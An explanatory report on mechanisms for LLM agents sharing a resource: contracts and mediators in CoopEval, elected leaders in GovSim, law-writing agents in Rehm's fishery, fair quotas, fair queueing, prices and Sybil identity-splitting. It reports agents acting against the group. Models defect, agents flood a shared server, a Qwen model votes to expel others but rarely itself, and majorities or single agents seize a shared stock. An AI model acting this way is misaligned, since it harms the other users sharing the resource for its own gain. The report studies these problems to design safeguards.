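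Contracts and mediators both change what an agent gains by defecting. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators earn 2 points each and two defectors earn 1 each, while a lone defector earns 3 and its partner 0. If both players accept a contract under which a lone defector pays its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 point and the partner with 2. Each player then earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

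A mediator is a program that players can let decide for them. It might cooperate if both players delegate, and defect if only one does. A player that refuses to delegate then can't exploit one that does. In CoopEval, the agents wrote the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

In the table, 0% is the payoff if everyone defects and 100% is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows payoffs after a simulation in which users switched to whichever models earned the most.

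| Mechanism | Average payoff | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own past actions | 32% | |
| Reputation, with past actions of partners' partners too | 23% | |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediators | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Every model earned more with repeated play, mediators or contracts than with no mechanism, but the ranking of the three varied by model. Contracts outperformed mediators for five of the six models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 86% with mediators and 56% with contracts, partly because it could be too generous to defectors. GPT-4o did best under repeated play. Tewolde and colleagues ran each combination of players only three times, so the averages are more reliable than any single match.

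CoopEval's low scores for reputation are hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' results. Ren's agents could choose their partners, whereas CoopEval matched agents at random. Ren's prompts also mentioned cooperation as a virtue, and some of the agents began with prosocial characters. In CoopEval, models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no history, so they were hardly using reputation to reward good behaviour.

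Tewolde and colleagues proved that self-interested players can sustain full cooperation under repeated play, mediators, contracts and the fuller form of reputation. For repeated play and reputation, the game must be likely enough to continue. Universal defection is also stable in each case, so the proof does not show that agents will end up cooperating. The games have only two or three players and no resource that can run out. To apply contracts to a shared server, the operator would need software that measures each agent's use and collects the payments.

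### Elected leaders

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to GovSim, the simulated commons described earlier. In each of up to six rounds, four candidates propose harvest policies and the other agents vote. The candidates' instructions give them different characters, from altruistic to competitive. The winner's policy then guides the group, but every agent still chooses its own catch.

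Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, groups with elected leaders survived 129% longer than groups without leaders and harvested 55% more. They also did better than the average group with a fixed leader, but that average includes some terrible leaders, as the survival times below show.

| Leadership | GPT-4o, 8 agents, honest | GPT-4o, 8 agents, deception allowed | GPT-4.1, 20 agents, honest |
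|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 rounds | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| Elected | 4.5 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.8 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In all three conditions, a fixed prosocial leader outperformed the average for elected leaders. Elections seem to help mainly by keeping competitive candidates out of power, since these candidates often received no votes. Elections are useful when nobody knows in advance which agent would lead well.

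The groups with and without leaders also differed in membership. When a group of eight elects a leader, half the agents are candidates, and the altruistic and prosocial candidates take modest catches whether or not they win. This could explain part of the improvement, but it explains less with 20 agents, where only four are candidates and the improvement was even larger. A leader's policy may also help by giving everyone a target, as GovSim's universalization sentence did.

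### Laws that agents write as code

An elected leader's policy is only advice, but the agents in Rehm's fishery can pass laws that the software enforces. Each round, an agent may write a law as a short Python program that changes catch limits, fines, savings or membership. The software tests the law on a copy of the game and shows voters the effects. If a majority approves, the law takes effect and stays in force.

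Rehm ran the eight models from the earlier comparison with and without this power to legislate. The table gives the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without any agent starving.

| Lake | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays at 100 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Capacity falls to 65 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Capacity falls to 56 | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the stable lake is promising but uncertain. It appeared in five of the eight models, and Mistral Small 4 did worse with laws. The *p*-value is 0.035, or 0.211 after correction for the six comparisons that Rehm made.

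At a capacity of 56, the lake can supply only 28 units a round, while five agents need 35. They can survive only by drawing on savings or reducing their number. Rehm tried three changes to this setting. Giving the group a treasury of 100 units and turning on extended reasoning each raised success to 27.5%. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised it to 15%, which was not a statistically significant gain. Ten of the 11 successful groups with a treasury kept all their members, whereas all 11 with extended reasoning removed some.

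The agents often proposed removing members but rarely agreed to it. Laws that named a member to remove made up 17% of proposals in the main runs, and only 1.6% of them passed. Catch limits made up 47%, and 35% of those passed. A group can therefore know which rule would save the resource and still fail to adopt it because the rule would harm some voters.

### Quotas, queues, reservations and prices

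Engineers can limit use without relying on agents to cooperate. The simplest method is to give each agent a fixed quota. Suppose four agents from different companies share a limit of 100 requests a minute and want 10, 20, 50 and 60. With quotas of 25 each, they get 10, 20, 25 and 25, which leaves 20 requests unused even though two agents want more.

Max-min fairness avoids this waste. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Each agent *i* with demand *d*ᵢ gets

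min(*d*ᵢ, *m*),

where *m* is the level at which the allocations add up to the capacity. An equal split would be 25 each. The first two agents need only 10 and 20, so the remaining 70 requests go equally to the other two. The result is 10, 20, 35 and 35, and *m* is 35.

This rule gives an agent no reason to exaggerate its demand. If the agent that wants 60 asks for 120, it still gets 35. Under a rule that divides the quota in proportion to demand, asking for 120 would raise its allocation from about 43 to 60.

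Agents don't have to state their demands in advance if the server uses fair queueing, which Alan Demers, Srinivasan Keshav and Scott Shenker analysed for computer networks in 1989. The weighted version gives some users a larger share. Each arriving request gets a tag

*F* = max(*V*, *F*′) + *L*/*w*,

where *V* is a clock that tracks the queue's progress, *F*′ is the tag of the same agent's previous request, *L* is the size of the request and *w* is the agent's weight. The server always takes the request with the lowest tag.

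Suppose agent A has a weight of 2, agent B has a weight of 1, and both send many requests of size 1 when the clock is at zero. A's requests get tags of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, while B's get 1, 2, 3 and 4. The server therefore handles two of A's requests for each of B's. Sending a thousand more requests would only lengthen A's own queue, which removes the incentive behind the flood of requests in Anthropic's bandwidth test. With language models, the length of an answer isn't known when the request arrives, so the server must estimate the request's size and correct the tag later.

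Fair shares can be useless for a job that needs a large block of capacity. In the earlier example of two jobs that each need 60 of 100 units, equal shares left both unfinished. A reservation system could give one job 60 units tonight and the other 60 tomorrow. But agents may book capacity they don't need, so the operator has to charge for unused bookings or cancel them.

Prices direct requests to the uses that agents value most. Suppose the requests of the four agents have these values:

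| Agent's demand | Value of each request |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 cents |
| 20 | 4 cents |
| 50 | 3 cents |
| 60 | 5 cents for the first 20, 1 cent for the other 40 |

At a price of 1.5 cents, the last agent buys only its 20 valuable requests. Total demand is then 10 + 20 + 50 + 20 = 100, which equals the capacity, and the requests served are worth 350 cents. Max-min fairness would serve requests worth 320 cents, because the last agent would use 15 places for requests worth 1 cent each.

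A price can also protect a stock that regrows. In the earlier five-agent example, an agent gained a net 0.6 units by taking one extra unit, so charging it more than 0.6 units, paid to the other agents, would make the extra unit unprofitable. But prices favour whoever has the most money, so a rich company's trivial job can displace a poor company's urgent one. The principal also needs to set a budget, because the agent is spending the principal's money.

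### The identity-splitting problem

A rule that is fair between accounts can still be unfair between the companies behind them. Suppose the agent that wants 60 requests opens a second account and asks for 30 from each. The demands are now 10, 20, 50, 30 and 30. After the first two demands are met, the other three accounts split the remaining 70 requests and get about 23.3 each, so the agent with two accounts gets two of the three shares.

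| Demand | One account each | One agent splits | Two agents split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| 50 | 35 | 23.3 | 36 |
| 60 | 35 | 46.7 | 36 |

The splitter gains 11.7 requests, all at the expense of the agent that wants 50. If that agent also splits, both get 36, and the honest agent that wants 20 loses two. Splitting into more accounts would increase the damage.

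The computer scientist John Douceur named this kind of abuse the Sybil attack in 2002. He showed that a network generally can't prevent it unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Signed messages like those on the July message board don't help, because one agent can hold many keys.

The operator can remove the advantage by dividing the quota among companies first and then among each company's agents. In the example, the splitter's two accounts would share 35 requests. This works only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same company, for instance by requiring a verified business or a payment card. Such checks matter less when the operator charges for requests, since two accounts pay the same for 60 requests as one would. Free trials bring the problem back, as GitLab found.

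### Enforced limits or self-governance?

The evidence from AI agents favours rules that software carries out. Restitution helped in all four model families tested. In CoopEval, the newer models nearly always defected without a mechanism, but contracts and mediators raised payoffs for all six models. An enforced quota also works on agents that are malicious, confused or unable to communicate.

The case for self-governance is that users know things the operator doesn't, such as which job is urgent, and can revise a rule when conditions change. Fixed limits can fail badly when demand or capacity changes. If only one of the four companies is working at night, a quota of 25 leaves three quarters of the capacity idle. If a lake's capacity falls from 100 to 65, a limit of 10 units for each of five agents lets them take 50, and the remaining 15 grow back to only 30.

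Limits can adapt to changing conditions without a vote. Fair queueing gives idle capacity to whoever needs it, and a limit of 10% of the current stock per agent would fall as the lake's stock fell. In Rehm's study, the laws that language-model agents made helped when the lake was stable but made almost no difference when its capacity fell, which is when the power to change the rules should have been most useful. These results don't suggest that agents adapt better through legislation.

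Self-governance also uses resources. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, each agent makes two model calls to propose a norm and vote on it. Ten agents doing this every minute would use 20 requests, a fifth of the quota in the example. Faulkner and colleagues allowed up to 50 messages per discussion. It makes more sense for agents to vote on the rules occasionally and let software apply them.

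Monitoring adds work when the software doesn't record everything. With a fine of 20 units in the five-agent fishery, the group must inspect each agent in more than 30% of rounds for the expected fine to exceed the 6-unit gain from overuse. That requires more than 1.5 inspections per round on average.

Identities that are easy to create harm self-governance even more than they harm quotas. If one of the four companies registers as four separate users, it holds four of the seven votes. An agent can also escape a bad reputation by returning under a new name. Communities can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, as the researchers Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001, but honest newcomers then suffer too.

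Even if no agent fakes its identity, a majority can vote itself most of the resource. Three of five agents could vote to take 16 units each and leave 1 for each of the others. The total would be 50, so the stock would survive, but two agents would get almost nothing. A single agent with enough power can do more harm. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, one agent could seize everything that was left.

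Rehm found signs that agents would vote this way. Qwen 3.5 122B supported its own removal laws 85% of the time when they named another agent and 3% when they named itself. The way a law was presented also affected votes in a controlled test, where voters approved a removal 8% of the time when the preview named the victim, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Two thirds of those who saw a summary of the delayed version mentioned the removal in their reasons, so most could tell what the law did.

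Who can impose safeguards depends on where the agents operate. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation governs, systems in which several organisations agree on common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can set quotas for all its agents. Several organisations have to negotiate, and none of them can change the whole system alone. In an open environment, a server's operator can still limit its own users but can't stop them from overloading another server.

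If a shared resource has an operator, the operator can enforce the total limit and a minimum share for each verified user, and let the users decide the rest. Rehm's software did part of this. It rejected catch limits too low for agents to feed themselves and laws that created or destroyed money, but it let a majority expel any agent.
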